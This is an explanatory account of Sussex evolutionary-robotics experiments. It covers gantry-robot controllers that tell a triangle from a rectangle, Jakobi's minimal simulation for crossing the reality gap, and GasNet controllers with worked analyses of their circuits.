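While daylight still reached the gantry, Harvey and colleagues saw the first sign that a change of lighting could impair an evolved controller. Controllers that worked well by day did badly at night under artificial light alone, and those that worked at night did badly by day.

This did not surprise the researchers. They tested each controller for only about three minutes, and daylight hardly changes in that time. A run of 15 generations lasted most of a day, so the population as a whole was exposed to both kinds of light. But each controller competed only with others tested at about the same time, so one that evolved in the afternoon gained nothing from being able to work at midnight.

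The researchers screened the gantry from most of the daylight and ran the target experiments under fluorescent ceiling lights. Screening kept the light steady but didn't make the controllers less sensitive to it. The researchers planned to later vary the lighting within each trial, so that only controllers that could cope with the changes would score well.

### The triangle controllers under flickering lamps

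Three years later, Nick Jakobi, then finishing a doctorate at Sussex, reported that the triangle controllers succeeded about 80% of the time within a restricted range of lighting. He said they failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds during the day or had the wrong ceiling lights on.

The Sussex group then hung lamps above the arena, each switching on and off at its own rate, and nicknamed them the disco lights. With the lamps on, the triangle controllers failed completely. By 1997 nobody had managed to evolve a controller on the gantry itself that worked under the lamps.

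Jakobi cited a personal communication from Phil Husbands for the 80% figure. He did not say how many trials it was based on or whether it covered one controller or several, and he gave no count for the complete failure either. But Husbands co-wrote the 1994 paper with two others and had little reason to make its results look worse than they were.

It is also unclear which paper shapes the figure refers to. Jakobi described the 1994 targets as 20 cm wide and 22.5 cm high, the same height as the walls, whereas Harvey and colleagues gave 21 by 29.5 cm. The shorter triangle has slightly less steep sides, which slope inwards by 0.44 cm per centimetre of height instead of 0.36. This should have made it a little easier to tell from the rectangle.

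Nobody at Sussex published an analysis of the failures, but the 1994 circuit suggests one cause. A single patch reaches the veto threshold at a brightness of about 11.3 out of 15. Under the lamps, a camera pixel pointed at bare wall could read as high as 13, so a strongly lit stretch of wall could affect the controller as white paper would. The robot would turn away from the triangle too soon if that stretch fell on the veto patch, and could set off towards an empty wall if it fell on the drive patch alone.

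### Why Jakobi went back to simulation

Jakobi used simulation to try to evolve a controller that could work under the lamps, although the Sussex group had built the gantry partly to avoid simulated vision. Tests on a real robot run in real time and wear out the machinery. But a controller evolved in simulation may come to depend on something that is true only in the computer, and then fail on the robot. Researchers call this difference between simulation and the real world the reality gap.

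The usual remedy was to model everything that might affect the robot, check the model against measurements and add realistic noise. Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff had argued in 1996 that as robots and tasks became more complicated, these simulations would become so slow to run, or so hard to build, that they saved no time.

Jakobi's answer was that a simulation has to be right only about the things a controller actually uses. If the designer can force controllers to rely on a few facts that hold both in the simulation and on the robot, the rest of the simulation can be wrong. He called those facts the base set, and set out three steps:

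1. Choose a base set large enough for the behaviour to be possible, and model it.
2. Vary everything else in the simulation at random from trial to trial, so widely that a controller depending on any of it will do badly in some trials.
3. Vary the base set slightly from trial to trial as well, to allow for errors in the model.

The second step pushes evolution towards controllers that ignore whatever the designer made up. The third favours controllers that tolerate small differences between the model and the real robot. Jakobi called this kind of simulation a minimal simulation, because the base set can be small and modelled crudely.

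The changes have to come between trials because a controller can use noise that is always present. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers in a simulation based on careful measurements of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about 6 cm across. When they gave the simulation more noise than the real robot had, some controllers came to depend on the extra noise and failed badly on the robot. The small-target controller on the gantry also used noise, in its case the random signal from a faulty touch input.

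Suppose a designer knows only that a sensor pointed at a wall returns a value between 0 and 13. If the simulation always returns 7, a controller can come to depend on that value. If it returns a new random number at every moment, a controller can rely on the constant fluctuation, or on an average of about 6.5. To remove these regularities, the designer has to make the value steady in some trials and changeable in others, and high in some and low in others. A controller can then rely only on the value being between 0 and 13.

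### What the simulated gantry contained

Jakobi's base set for the triangle task had two members. One was the way the robot moved in response to its motor signals. The other was a pair of brightness ranges for pixels that pointed at a wall:

- a pixel that fell on bare wall read between 0 and 13
- a pixel that fell on either white target read 14 or 15

These ranges held almost all the time on the real gantry, even under the flickering lamps, and they were enough to distinguish a white shape from a dark wall. Each visual input was now a single pixel instead of the average of a patch. The genes set how many pixels the controller used and where they were.

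In the simulation, pixels that fell on the floor or ceiling could take any value from 0 to 15. The floor and ceiling carry no information about triangles, so Jakobi saw no reason to model them accurately. But if their simulated brightness had followed any reliable pattern, a controller might have steered by it and then failed on the robot.

To decide what a pixel saw, the program worked out how high up the wall its line of sight landed:

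height = 19.5 + d × tan ψ

Here 19.5 is the height of the mirror in centimetres, d is the distance to the wall along that line and ψ is the pixel's angle above the horizontal. A result below 0 meant the pixel pointed at the floor, and one above 22.5 meant it pointed at the ceiling. For example, a pixel aimed 5 degrees upwards lands about 21 cm up a wall 20 cm away, so its reading is useful. From 50 cm away it lands at about 24 cm, above the top of the wall, so its reading is useless. A successful controller needed pixels that fell on the wall at the distances where it used them.

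At the start of each trial, the program picked one of three ways to generate values within the permitted ranges:

- **Changing with time.** Each pixel had its own random value, which changed every two seconds on average, whatever the robot did.
- **Changing with direction.** Each pixel had its own random value, which changed only as the robot turned. The robot could turn by anything up to 50 degrees between one change and the next.
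- **Constant.** Every pixel on bare wall had the same value for the whole trial, and every pixel on a target had the same higher value.

A controller that relied on flicker would have had none to detect in a trial with constant values. One that used a bright stretch of wall as a landmark would have failed when the brightness changed with time. In some constant trials the walls would have been at 13 and the targets at 14, only one level apart. The program also added noise of up to 1.2 levels to every reading, so even that difference could briefly disappear.

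The program varied the robot's body and surroundings too. The real mirror was slightly warped and was not at exactly 45 degrees, so an object seemed to change shape and drift upwards as the robot approached it. The rollers that carried the gantry slid along their rails instead of rolling, and the loose drive belts could lose a rapid series of commands. Jakobi's simulation used a different set of errors in each trial, over a range wide enough to include the real ones, rather than trying to model these faults in detail.

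| What changed from trial to trial | Range |
|---|---|
| vertical angle added to every pixel | −1 to −8 degrees |
| horizontal angle added to every pixel | −3 to 3 degrees |
| sideways shift of each corner of each target | up to 5 cm either way |
| error in the wheel speeds | up to 0.5 cm a second either way |
| momentum, a number that set how slowly the robot changed speed | 1 to 4 |
| position of the triangle | left of the rectangle in half the trials, right in the other half |
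| starting position | one of four |

The corners moved independently, which distorted both targets. In extreme cases, one side of the rectangle could slope as much as a normal side of the triangle, or one side of the triangle could be vertical. A controller that needed an exact slope would not have scored reliably.

Swapping the targets ruled out another easy solution, because a controller that always went to the left-hand shape could reach the triangle in only half the trials. In 1994, Harvey and colleagues did not report swapping the targets.

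### Three years of trials in 12 hours

Jakobi evolved a population of 100 controllers. Each had eight trials of up to 20 simulated seconds, four with the triangle on the left and four with it on the right. A trial ended when time ran out or the robot hit a wall, and the score was 100 minus the robot's distance from the triangle in centimetres. Fitness was the average score over the eight trials, whereas in the earlier gantry tasks it was the worst score. The best 25 controllers produced the next generation.

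The networks were also of a new type, in which each unit was a switch that turned on when its total input reached a threshold. Evolution could set the threshold of every unit and the strength of every connection, both of which were fixed in the 1994 networks. A unit could therefore evolve to switch on at a brightness of 14 and stay off at 13.

The controller that Jakobi tested had 47 units and eight pixels, and came from a run of nearly 6,000 generations. The run took about 12 hours on a workstation. Its some 4.8 million trials would have taken 96 million seconds, or about three years, on the real gantry. The original triangle task took roughly 1,800 trials over 15 generations. The difference may explain why nobody had evolved a controller for the flickering lamps on the gantry itself.

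In the simulation, the robot began by turning clockwise in a tight circle. If the rectangle came into view, the robot turned faster until the rectangle was out of view. When the triangle came into view, the robot headed for it and corrected its course on the way.

### 195 successes in 200 trials

Jakobi then ran the controller on the real gantry with all the lamps flickering. The robot did 100 trials with the triangle on each side, rotating through the same four starting positions. A trial counted as a success if the robot finished inside a marked rectangle extending about 10 cm to either side of the triangle and 15 cm out from the wall. Jakobi had to watch throughout and restart the test several times because the motors tended to seize and the software tended to crash.

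With the triangle on the right, the robot succeeded in 98 of the 100 trials. One failure happened while Jakobi was polishing the gantry rails to stop the motors jamming, and his body blocked some of the light. In the other, the robot drove into a wall for no obvious reason. Jakobi suggested that freak noise, or a mechanical or software error, may have caused it.

With the triangle on the left, the robot succeeded in 97 trials. The three failures all began at the starting position furthest from the triangle, and each time the robot turned past the triangle without fixing on it. In two trials, it found the triangle on the next pass but ran out of time while driving towards it. In the third, it missed the triangle again, and the trial ended before it could come back round. Jakobi thought the robot would almost certainly have arrived in all three with more time.

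Randomisation alone cannot explain the large difference from the 1994 controllers, because Jakobi also changed the type of network, the visual inputs and the fitness function, and ran evolution for hundreds of times as many generations. He did not report a run with the new network and constant lighting, which would have separated these causes. The 200 trials also tested only one controller, and only from the four positions used during its evolution.

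Results from other robots make it more likely that the method itself was responsible. In the same paper, Jakobi evolved a Khepera controller that had to remember which side of a corridor a light had shone from and turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulation had only straight corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the simulation moved it into the middle of a second and randomised the sensor readings from the stretch of wall behind it, where the real maze had an opening. The real robot turned the right way in all 60 trials, 20 of them in a corridor narrower than any in the simulation. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi applied the method to an eight-legged walking robot with 16 motors.

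### Could the 1994 type of network have coped?

Jakobi first used the veto network, genetic algorithm and fitness function from 1994 because he wanted a direct comparison. Repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller, so he abandoned all three. He inferred from the failures that veto networks could not be as robust as his simulation required.

A year later, Jakobi and colleagues reported veto networks that did the task under the flickering lamps. These took 6,000 generations or more to evolve, about as long as the networks of switches. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Husbands, Smith and colleagues wrote that such a controller had to get the real robot to the triangle in at least 30 trials in a row under the lamps, with the robot and the targets in random positions. This test was stricter than the 1997 test in one respect, because the robot no longer began from four familiar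 places.

Neither paper explained why the earlier attempts had failed. The successful veto networks show that Jakobi gave up on the network type too soon, but because they used single pixels, they do not show that the original arrangement of averaged patches could have worked. Jakobi and colleagues themselves made the general point that an evolutionary search may fail to find a kind of solution only because such solutions are hard to find.

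The later success showed that veto networks could do the task under changing light. The 1994 controllers, which failed when the light changed, had evolved under steady light, where selection did not favour networks that could handle such changes.

### What the designer has to foresee

The researchers had learned what the 1994 controllers relied on by tracing their circuits or watching them go wrong. With minimal simulation, the designer does much of that work before evolution begins. The designer can tell that the finished network ignores the exact brightness of the walls without reading the network, since one that depended on it would not have scored well across many trials.

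Jakobi illustrated the benefit with a well-known story about an American military network that learned to pick out photographs containing tanks. All the photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and all those without in the afternoon, so the network had learned to distinguish morning from afternoon. Jakobi, who cited no source for the story, wrote that such a network could not evolve in a minimal simulation. That is true only if the designer varies the light. A designer who didn't notice the difference between morning and afternoon would build it into the simulation as well.

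Jakobi acknowledged that the hardest part of the method is identifying everything that needs to be varied, because accidental features of a simulation can be subtle. He also accepted that a designer can rarely be sure the random versions of a feature have nothing in common. He relied on controllers evolving to ignore a very unreliable feature much more easily than they evolve to detect a hidden regularity in it.

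The designer can see from the scores when a simulation varies too much, because no good controller evolves. Too little variation is much harder to notice because the scores look excellent, and the weakness may not show until somebody tests the robot in conditions that expose it.

Even in a well-designed minimal simulation, evolution can use only the features the designer chose to include, whereas on the real gantry it could use any dependable feature of the room, including ones nobody had thought of. Jakobi thought this limitation was worth accepting to get controllers that did the intended task without depending on quirks of one particular room.

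His own simulation always had one triangle and one rectangle, both white and as tall as the wall. More importantly, bare wall never read above 13, apart from the small noise on each reading. In the simulation, controllers therefore never encountered a reflection as bright as white paper, like the spots of light that some of the 1994 controllers had chased.

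## Did other evolutionary runs find different solutions?

Minimal simulation made evolutionary runs on the triangle task fast enough to repeat many times, so the Sussex group could find out whether the 1994 controller's solution was typical. By 1998 they had evolved more than 100 successful controllers of a new type, the GasNet, as well as successful veto networks and networks of switches. According to their reports, all of these controllers distinguished the triangle from the rectangle in one or both of two closely related ways, one of which the 1994 controller had used.

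### Networks with simulated gas

In most artificial neural networks, units affect one another only through their connections. Nitric oxide, a gas that some nerve cells release, has molecules small enough to pass through cell membranes, so it spreads in all directions and can change how nearby cells respond, even without a connection between them. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Husbands and colleagues built a loose imitation of this process into a robot controller. They did not intend it as a model of a real nervous system.

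The units of a GasNet have positions on a flat square plane, and the connections between them have a strength of +1 or −1. At each time step, a unit's output O is

O = tanh[k × (S + I) + b]

where S is the sum of the signals that arrived from other units, I is the brightness of a camera pixel if the unit receives one, and b is a constant set by the genes. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The multiplier k determines how steeply the output rises with the input. If k is negative, the output falls as the input rises.

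Gas acts by changing k. A unit can release one of two simulated gases, either when its output exceeds 0.5 or when the concentration of a particular gas around it exceeds 0.1. At a distance d from the unit, the concentration C is

- C = e^(−2d/r) × T if d is less than r
- C = 0 if d is greater than r

Here r is the furthest distance the gas can reach, between 10% and 60% of the plane's width. T climbs steadily from 0 to 1 while the unit releases gas and falls back to 0 after it stops. The genes set r and the time T takes to rise or fall, which ranges from 1 to 11 time steps.

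There are eleven possible values of k: −4, −2, −1, −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Gas 1 moves a unit up this list from its default value, and gas 2 moves it down. For example, suppose a unit's default is 0.5, the eighth value. Gas 1 at a concentration of 0.5 moves it halfway towards the eleventh place, to 9.5, which the program rounds down to the ninth value, 1. Gas 2 at the same concentration halves its place from eight to four, where k is −0.5. If b is zero, the unit then responds to a bright pixel with a negative output instead of a positive one, although its connections haven't changed.

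### Forty runs with and without gas

Husbands and colleagues compared GasNets with otherwise identical networks in which the gas had no effect, to test whether the gas helped evolution. They also tried two ways of encoding the connections. In the "segments" scheme, each unit excited every unit in one slice of a circle around it and inhibited every unit in another slice. In the "points" scheme, a unit's genes specified four points on the plane, and the unit connected to the unit nearest each point, if one was close enough. They did ten runs of each combination, 40 in all.

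As in Jakobi's 1997 experiment, evolution chose which of the image's roughly 1,250 pixels the controller received. It could also set a brightness below which a unit ignored its pixel. Each population had 100 controllers, which reproduced by mutation alone because early tests had shown no advantage in combining genes from two parents. The fitness function measured how much of the starting distance to the triangle the robot covered, and gave more weight to a controller's worse trials. With 16 trials, a controller that reached the triangle in eight and got no closer in the other eight would score about 0.26, while one that covered half the distance every time would score 0.5.

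As with the veto networks, consistent success meant at least 30 successful trials in a row on the real robot. The table shows how many generations the runs took to achieve it.

| Connections | Gas | Mean | Median | Fastest run | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| segments | on | 1,305 | 1,050 | 300 | 3,100 |
| segments | off | 3,305 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| points | on | 970 | 825 | 200 | 2,300 |
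| points | off | 5,340 | 4,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

The researchers stopped any run that had not succeeded by generation 10,000. Four of the ten points runs without gas reached this limit, so the mean of 5,340 generations understates how long they would have needed.

Husbands and colleagues compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every run in one group with every run in the other and counts how often each group had the faster run. Counting each tie as half, the runs with gas were faster in 84 of the 100 pairings under the segments scheme and 87.5 under the points scheme. If gas made no difference, the probabilities of results at least this lopsided would be 0.0089 and 0.0029, respectively.

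### How the network types compared

Jakobi and colleagues had already compared four types of network on the same task. They did 5 to 15 runs with most types and more than 15 with the two-gas GasNet. The four-gas GasNet was an earlier version with a different output function.

| Network | Generations to a successful controller | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| network of switches | 6,000 or more | most complex |
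| veto network | 6,000 or more | intermediate |
| four-gas GasNet | 1,000 to 3,000 | very simple |
| two-gas GasNet | often under 500, sometimes up to 3,000 | very simple |

The gas cannot explain the whole difference between GasNets and the older types. Even with the gas switched off, the 1998 networks needed fewer generations on average than the veto networks or the networks of switches. The units in the 1998 networks had a different output function, whose slope and constant could evolve separately for each unit. The genetic algorithms and encodings also differed.

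Later runs on the triangle task also showed an advantage for gas. In *Temporally adaptive networks*, Smith, Husbands and O'Shea did 20 runs in each condition, with up to a million evaluations (10,000 generations) per run. They counted a run as successful if it achieved a perfect score in simulation for 30 generations in a row, not in 30 trials on the real robot. With the segments scheme and mutation alone, every GasNet run succeeded, but a quarter of the runs without gas failed. With the points scheme, 45% of the runs without gas failed.

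On another shape task, GasNets did worse than continuous-time recurrent neural networks (CTRNNs), whose units can change their activity gradually, each at its own rate. In *GasNets and CTRNNs*, Magg and Philippides simulated a robot that moved from side to side under falling objects, sensed them with seven distance-measuring rays, and had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. CTRNNs reached an average best score of 0.990 out of 1 after about 100 generations. Standard GasNets averaged 0.882 after nearly 200 generations, close to the limit for each run, and GasNets without gas averaged 0.775.

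Much of this difference came from the connection strengths each type of network allowed. A CTRNN's connections could take any strength within a range, whereas a GasNet's were +1 or −1. When Magg and Philippides allowed GasNets to have finely graded connections between all their units, their average rose to 0.954. When they restricted the CTRNNs to three connection strengths, the CTRNNs' average fell to 0.874. The advantage of gas on the triangle task therefore does not show that GasNets are better at telling shapes apart in general.

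### Comparing two pixels

Despite these differences in speed and structure, Husbands and colleagues found the same two strategies among all the successful controllers. Both depended on two pixels placed so that the triangle's sloping side affected them differently.

In what can be called the brightness strategy, the robot moved until one pixel was bright and the other was darker. The 1994 controller had used the same strategy with patches. The pixels were positioned so that this combination occurred reliably only when the robot faced the triangle. The researchers published a sketch of the strategy but no measurements, so the illustration here uses an invented layout with a triangle and a rectangle, both 20 cm wide and 22.5 cm high.

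Suppose one pixel lands 5 cm up the wall, and the other lands 15 cm up and 2 cm further right. As the robot turns, both pixels slide sideways across the wall. On the rectangle, the lower pixel is on white paper while the upper one is on dark wall for only 2 cm, at the right-hand edge. On the triangle, the same combination lasts for 6.4 cm on the right and another 2.4 cm on the left.

From 80 cm away, crossing the 6.4 cm stretch takes about 4.6 degrees of turning, and crossing the 2 cm stretch on the rectangle takes about 1.4. A controller that ignores very brief signals could tell them apart. If the upper pixel were directly above the lower one, the rectangle would never produce the combination.

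### Which pixel turns bright first?

In the order strategy, one pixel sat directly above the other, and the robot approached a target only if the lower pixel turned bright well before the upper one.

To calculate the lead, let b be the width of the triangle's base and H its height, and let the two pixels land at heights z₁ and z₂. At a height z, the triangle's edge is (b/2) × z/H further in than the corner of its base. The lower pixel therefore reaches the white paper ahead of the upper one by a distance along the wall of

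lead = (b/2) × (z₂ − z₁) / H

A rectangle's edge is vertical, so both pixels reach it together and the lead is zero. For the triangle in the example, with pixels at heights of 5 and 15 cm, the lead is 10 × 10 / 22.5, or about 4.4 cm. From 80 cm away, that is about 3 degrees of turning.

The angle stays almost the same as the robot gets closer. At 40 cm, the same two pixels land only 5 cm apart on the wall, so the lead is 2.2 cm, which from that distance is again about 3 degrees. A controller can therefore use the same rule at different distances, as long as both pixels still land on the wall.

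Three degrees is a small margin on the gantry, where the mirror turned in steps of 3.75 degrees. A single step could carry both pixels onto the triangle at once, and the controller would detect no difference in order. Wider spacing between the pixels would increase the lead, but only up to half the width of the base. In this example, that limit is 10 cm, or about 7 degrees from 80 cm away.

The robot's turning speed also had to suit the spacing of its pixels and the delay in its network. Smith, Husbands and colleagues (2002), in *Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity*, analysed a GasNet that responded only if its lower pixel had been bright for at least four time steps, or about 0.4 seconds, before the upper one. If the lower pixel led by 3 degrees, the robot would have to turn no faster than about 8 degrees a second for the network to respond.

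The delay also protected the controller from brief flashes of light. Husbands and colleagues reported that many controllers used a few extra pixels to cope with the flickering lamps. They did not explain what each extra pixel did, but said typical successful networks used two or three pixels in total.

### A controller that timed the white paper

Smith and colleagues also analysed two controllers, a GasNet and a network without gas, that used a cue not on the 1998 list. Both measured how long a pixel in the upper half of the view stayed bright. The triangle is narrow near the top, so the pixel crosses it quickly. At a height of 15 cm, the triangle in the earlier example is 6.7 cm wide and the rectangle is 20 cm wide, so a robot turning at a steady speed takes about three times as long to sweep across the rectangle.

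In both controllers, another part of the network, which received its visual input slightly later in the turn, made the robot approach any bright object. If the upper pixel had been bright for a long time, the controller suppressed the approach and the robot turned past the rectangle. If the pixel had been bright only briefly, the robot drove towards the triangle.

The GasNet used gas for timing. Two units released gas while their pixels were bright, and the longer they released it, the more built up around a third unit. If there was enough gas, the third unit shut off the forward drive to the right wheel. The network without gas needed a loop of three fully connected units, whose activity took about 10 time steps to settle after the pixel turned bright and about 30 to die away afterwards.

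Smith and colleagues thought that the gas timer was easier for evolution to adjust, and that this helped explain why GasNets evolved faster. To test this, they doubled the speed of the robot's motors and let only the timing parts of the two networks evolve again. The GasNet took 10 generations on average to recover a perfect score, and the network without gas took 409. With motors at a quarter of their usual speed, the averages were 30 and 591.

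Because this pair might have favoured gas unfairly, the researchers repeated the test with 20 controllers of each type and let the whole network evolve. The difference was much smaller. At double speed, the GasNets took 107 generations on average and the others 240. At quarter speed, the averages were 108 and 116. Easier timing probably explains some of the GasNets' advantage, but the first pair's dramatic results were not typical.

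The timing cue also raises doubts about how precisely the 1998 papers had classified the controllers. The GasNet with the timer received pixels at units 4, 8 and 9. So did a GasNet that Jakobi and colleagues had assigned to the order strategy, and it may well be the same network. They had assigned another GasNet, with pixels at units 6 and 7, to the brightness strategy, but it appears to be the one that Husbands and colleagues later found to depend on order. The finding that the controllers all exploited the triangle's sloping sides is more secure than the exact division into two strategies.

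### Why did the runs agree?

Few other solutions were possible, because the shapes differed mainly in the triangle's sloping sides. Under the lamps, a pixel showed little more than whether it was on white paper, so one reading from one pixel could not distinguish the shapes. The controller had to compare pixels at different places or follow at least one of them over time as the robot turned. Measuring the triangle's smaller area would have taken many more pixels.

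The small starting networks also favoured simple solutions. In the 1998 comparison, networks in the first generation had 13 to 15 units, four of which drove the wheels and could not receive pixels. Each of the others had a roughly even chance of receiving one, so a typical starting network would have had about five units that did. Evolution could add more, but Husbands and colleagues thought that the encoding, the robot, the task and the small networks together had made it easy to evolve controllers that needed very little vision. Large starting networks might have led to more elaborate solutions, but the papers do not report a comparison with them.

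The encoding is less likely to be the main reason. The veto networks had a simpler encoding than the GasNets and the networks of switches, yet Jakobi and colleagues found the same strategies in all of them. The exact fitness function does not seem to have been decisive either. *Brains, Gases and Robots* (Husbands, Smith and colleagues, 1998) reports the same two strategies in GasNets scored by their average final distance from the triangle, with no extra weight on bad trials.

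However, all of these later controllers evolved in Jakobi's minimal simulation or a close variant of it, so cues that depended on the floor, the ceiling or fine differences in brightness were never available. Repeating the runs could show that evolution often found the same solution under these conditions, but not that it would have done so in a simulation with richer vision.

The 1994 controller evolved on the real gantry and still used the brightness strategy. This makes it less likely that the strategy was merely a product of the simulation, although this is evidence from only one controller.

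The total of more than 100 GasNets may also overstate how often evolution found these strategies independently. Only 36 of the 40 runs in the 1998 comparison succeeded, and half of the 40 had the gas switched off. Husbands and colleagues did not say how many separate runs produced these GasNets. Controllers from the same population would be close relatives and could share a strategy inherited from a common ancestor.

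## How could a controller reach the triangle after it had stopped looking?

One GasNet used its camera to find the triangle but not to drive to it. When its lower pixel turned bright well before its upper one, it began a fixed movement that no later image could change. This is open-loop control, whereas closed-loop control uses sensory feedback to keep correcting the movement. In *Brains, Gases and Robots*, Husbands and colleagues labelled this network's diagram "ballistic" and that of a closed-loop controller "tracking".

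Husbands and colleagues reported that most successful GasNets relied on vision all the way to the triangle. The ballistic controller did not, but it passed the same test on the real robot as the others. Because it had only two pixels and eight units, one of which did nothing, the researchers could explain its behaviour from its equations in more detail than anyone had published for the 1994 triangle controller.

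### Back motors as brakes

Each wheel had a forward motor unit and a back motor unit. A motor unit counted as on whenever its output was above zero. If only the forward unit was on, the wheel ran forwards at full speed. If both were on, they cancelled out and the wheel stopped.

In this network both forward units were always on, so the back units worked as brakes. During the search, the left back unit stayed on and held the left wheel still while the right wheel ran, which turned the robot anticlockwise. To drive towards the triangle, the network had to release the left wheel.

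The right back unit came on for one time step in every eight, regardless of the camera input. These brief pulses made little difference during the search, but the robot could not have reached the triangle without them.

### One pulse every eight steps

The right back unit, unit 2, inhibited itself and also received constant inhibition from unit 5. If y is its output at one time step, its output at the next is

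y′ = tanh(−K(y + 0.44) − 0.66)

Here 0.44 is the output of unit 5, and K is the multiplier that gas can change. Without gas, K is 4.

For any K there is a value of y at which y′ equals y, so an output that starts exactly there stays the same. Each step multiplies a small disturbance from this fixed point by the slope of the equation there, which is −K(1 − y²). If the slope is between −1 and 1, the disturbance shrinks and the fixed point is stable, but outside that range the disturbance grows.

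- With K = 4, the fixed point is about −0.48 and the slope is −4 × (1 − 0.48²), or about −3.1. Each step roughly triples any disturbance and reverses its direction, until the output swings between about 0.9 and −1.
- With K = 0.25, the fixed point is about −0.56 and the slope is about −0.17. Disturbances quickly die away.

Gas moves the unit between these two conditions. Unit 2 releases gas 1 when its output rises above 0.5, and gas 1 makes unit 5 release gas 2. Gas 2 cuts unit 2's K from 4 to 0.25 for a single step. Both gases then disappear and K returns to 4.

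The table shows one cycle, calculated from the equation with the reduced K applied at the second step after a pulse. This timing gives the output of −0.48 that Husbands and colleagues reported for that step.

| Step | K | Output of unit 2 | Right wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.61 | stopped |
| 1 | 4 | −1.00 | running |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.48 | running |
| 3 | 4 | −0.48 | running |
| 4 | 4 | −0.47 | running |
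| 5 | 4 | −0.52 | running |
| 6 | 4 | −0.34 | running |
| 7 | 4 | −0.79 | running |
| 8 | 4 | 0.61 | stopped |

The single step with a low K leaves the output within 0.002 of the unstable fixed point. The swings therefore start out tiny and take five steps to grow, and the next swing is large enough to produce a pulse. The timing is so sensitive to unit 5's output that repeating the calculation requires the more exact value of 0.446. Using 0.44 gives a cycle of nine steps.

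Similar circuits evolved in several other GasNets and served various purposes. Their rhythm depended on the distances between units and on the genes that controlled the gas.

### A switch that stays on

Unit 6 received input from the upper pixel and unit 7 from the pixel directly below it. Both ignored any brightness below 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, which helped to separate white paper from bare wall.

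Smith and colleagues gave this equation for unit 7, where I is the brightness of its pixel, or zero if the pixel is below the threshold:

y′ = tanh(K(y + I) − 0.32)

With K at its normal value of 2, the equation has three fixed points in the dark, at about −0.98, 0.33 and 0.90. The slope, here K(1 − y²), is about 0.08 at the lowest and 0.4 at the highest, both below 1, and about 1.8 at the middle one. Unit 7 can therefore rest at either −0.98 or 0.90, and 0.33 is the tipping point between them. The unit starts each trial at 0 and falls to −0.98. If light on the lower pixel pushes it past the tipping point, it can stay near 0.90 after the light has gone.

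While unit 7 is low, the left back unit stays on and holds the left wheel still. When unit 7 goes high, it turns the left back unit off, and the left wheel starts.

When the upper pixel is bright, unit 6 releases gas 2, which quickly reaches unit 7 and changes its K from 2 to −0.25. Unit 7 then settles at about −0.43 even if its own pixel is bright, and the robot keeps turning.

Unit 7 also releases gas 2 when it is high, and this gas stops unit 6 from becoming active enough to release its own gas. But gas 2 builds up more slowly than unit 6's gas, so if both pixels turn bright together, unit 6 shuts unit 7 down. Unit 7 suppresses unit 6 only if its own pixel has already been bright for at least four steps, or about 0.4 seconds, when the upper one turns bright.

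After that, the network is locked. Unit 6 cannot release gas no matter how bright its pixel becomes, and unit 7 keeps itself high without any light. The table, adapted from Smith and colleagues, applies to the network before it locks.

| Upper pixel | Lower pixel | Which turned bright first | Left wheel | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark | dark | neither | stopped | turns quickly anticlockwise |
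| bright | dark | upper | stopped | turns quickly anticlockwise |
| bright | bright | upper | stopped | turns quickly anticlockwise |
| bright | bright | both together | stopped, apart from a brief interruption | turns quickly anticlockwise |
| dark | bright | lower, by at least four steps | running | locks into a slow clockwise curve |
| bright | bright | lower, by at least four steps | running | locks into a slow clockwise curve |

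The pulse circuit and the switch are not directly connected. Both depend on gas, and both stopped working when the researchers turned it off.

### Turning past the triangle and curving back

As the robot turns anticlockwise, its pixels meet the right-hand edge of each target first. On the rectangle, the pixels turn bright at nearly the same time, so the robot turns past it, slowing slightly at most. On the triangle, the lower pixel turns bright first, and the network locks.

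By the time the left wheel gets going, the robot has turned too far. The switch takes several steps to work, and momentum keeps the robot turning a little longer. If it then drove straight, it would hit the wall to the left of the triangle.

The pulses prevent this. The left wheel now runs all the time and the right wheel runs for seven steps in every eight, so the robot curves gently to the right and back to the triangle.

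The size of the curve follows from the wheel speeds. If the wheels are a distance w apart and the right one averages seven-eighths of the left one's speed, the robot follows a circle of radius

(w/2) × (1 + 7/8) / (1 − 7/8) = 7.5w

If w equals the robot's width of 15 cm, the radius is about 112 cm. On this curve, a robot that starts out heading 20 degrees to the left of the triangle reaches it after about 80 cm. If the triangle is only 40 cm away, the robot has to start out heading about 10 degrees to the left of it.

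The robot may turn past the triangle's centre by roughly the amount that the curve corrects at each distance. Suppose it always turns another 25 degrees (an invented figure) after the lower pixel meets the triangle's right-hand corner. From 80 cm, the corner is about 7 degrees to the right of the centre, so the robot ends up 18 degrees past the centre. From 40 cm, the corner is about 14 degrees to the right, so the robot ends up 11 degrees past. These are close to the 20 and 10 degrees that the curve corrects, so one fixed movement could work from both distances.

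The scoring was also lenient. Under the fitness function in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, a robot earned full marks for a trial if it came within 10 cm of the triangle at any moment. It did not have to stop there or see the triangle when it arrived.

### When the fixed movement would fail

Smith and colleagues described the pulse rate as perfectly tuned to the speed and size of the robot's wheels, the size of the triangle and the size of the arena. A different rate or a different arena would have lowered the controller's score. The controller could not measure any of these speeds and sizes, but they stayed much the same from trial to trial, and evolution had built their values into the timing of its circuits.

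The triangle also had to stay where it was. If someone moved it after the network had locked, the robot would probably still drive to the old position. The best small-target controller of 1994 could follow a white cylinder as the researchers pushed it around. But locking had an advantage in a room full of flickering lamps, because flashes could not change the robot's course once it was on its way.

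Before the network locked, a flash of light could send the robot in the wrong direction. If a lamp lit the part of the scene under the lower pixel and left the part under the upper pixel dark, the controller would respond as if it had swept across a triangle. The robot would then drive towards whatever was there, with no way to detect the error.

Smith and colleagues' equation suggests that the four-step lead was a weaker filter against such flashes than they thought. Two steps of full brightness on the lower pixel raise unit 7 from −0.98 to 0.81, well past the tipping point, and nothing in the equation brings it down again if the upper pixel stays dark. On this reading, a flash of 0.2 seconds on the lower pixel alone could lock the network. The four-step lead matters when the upper pixel turns bright as well, as it does on a target.

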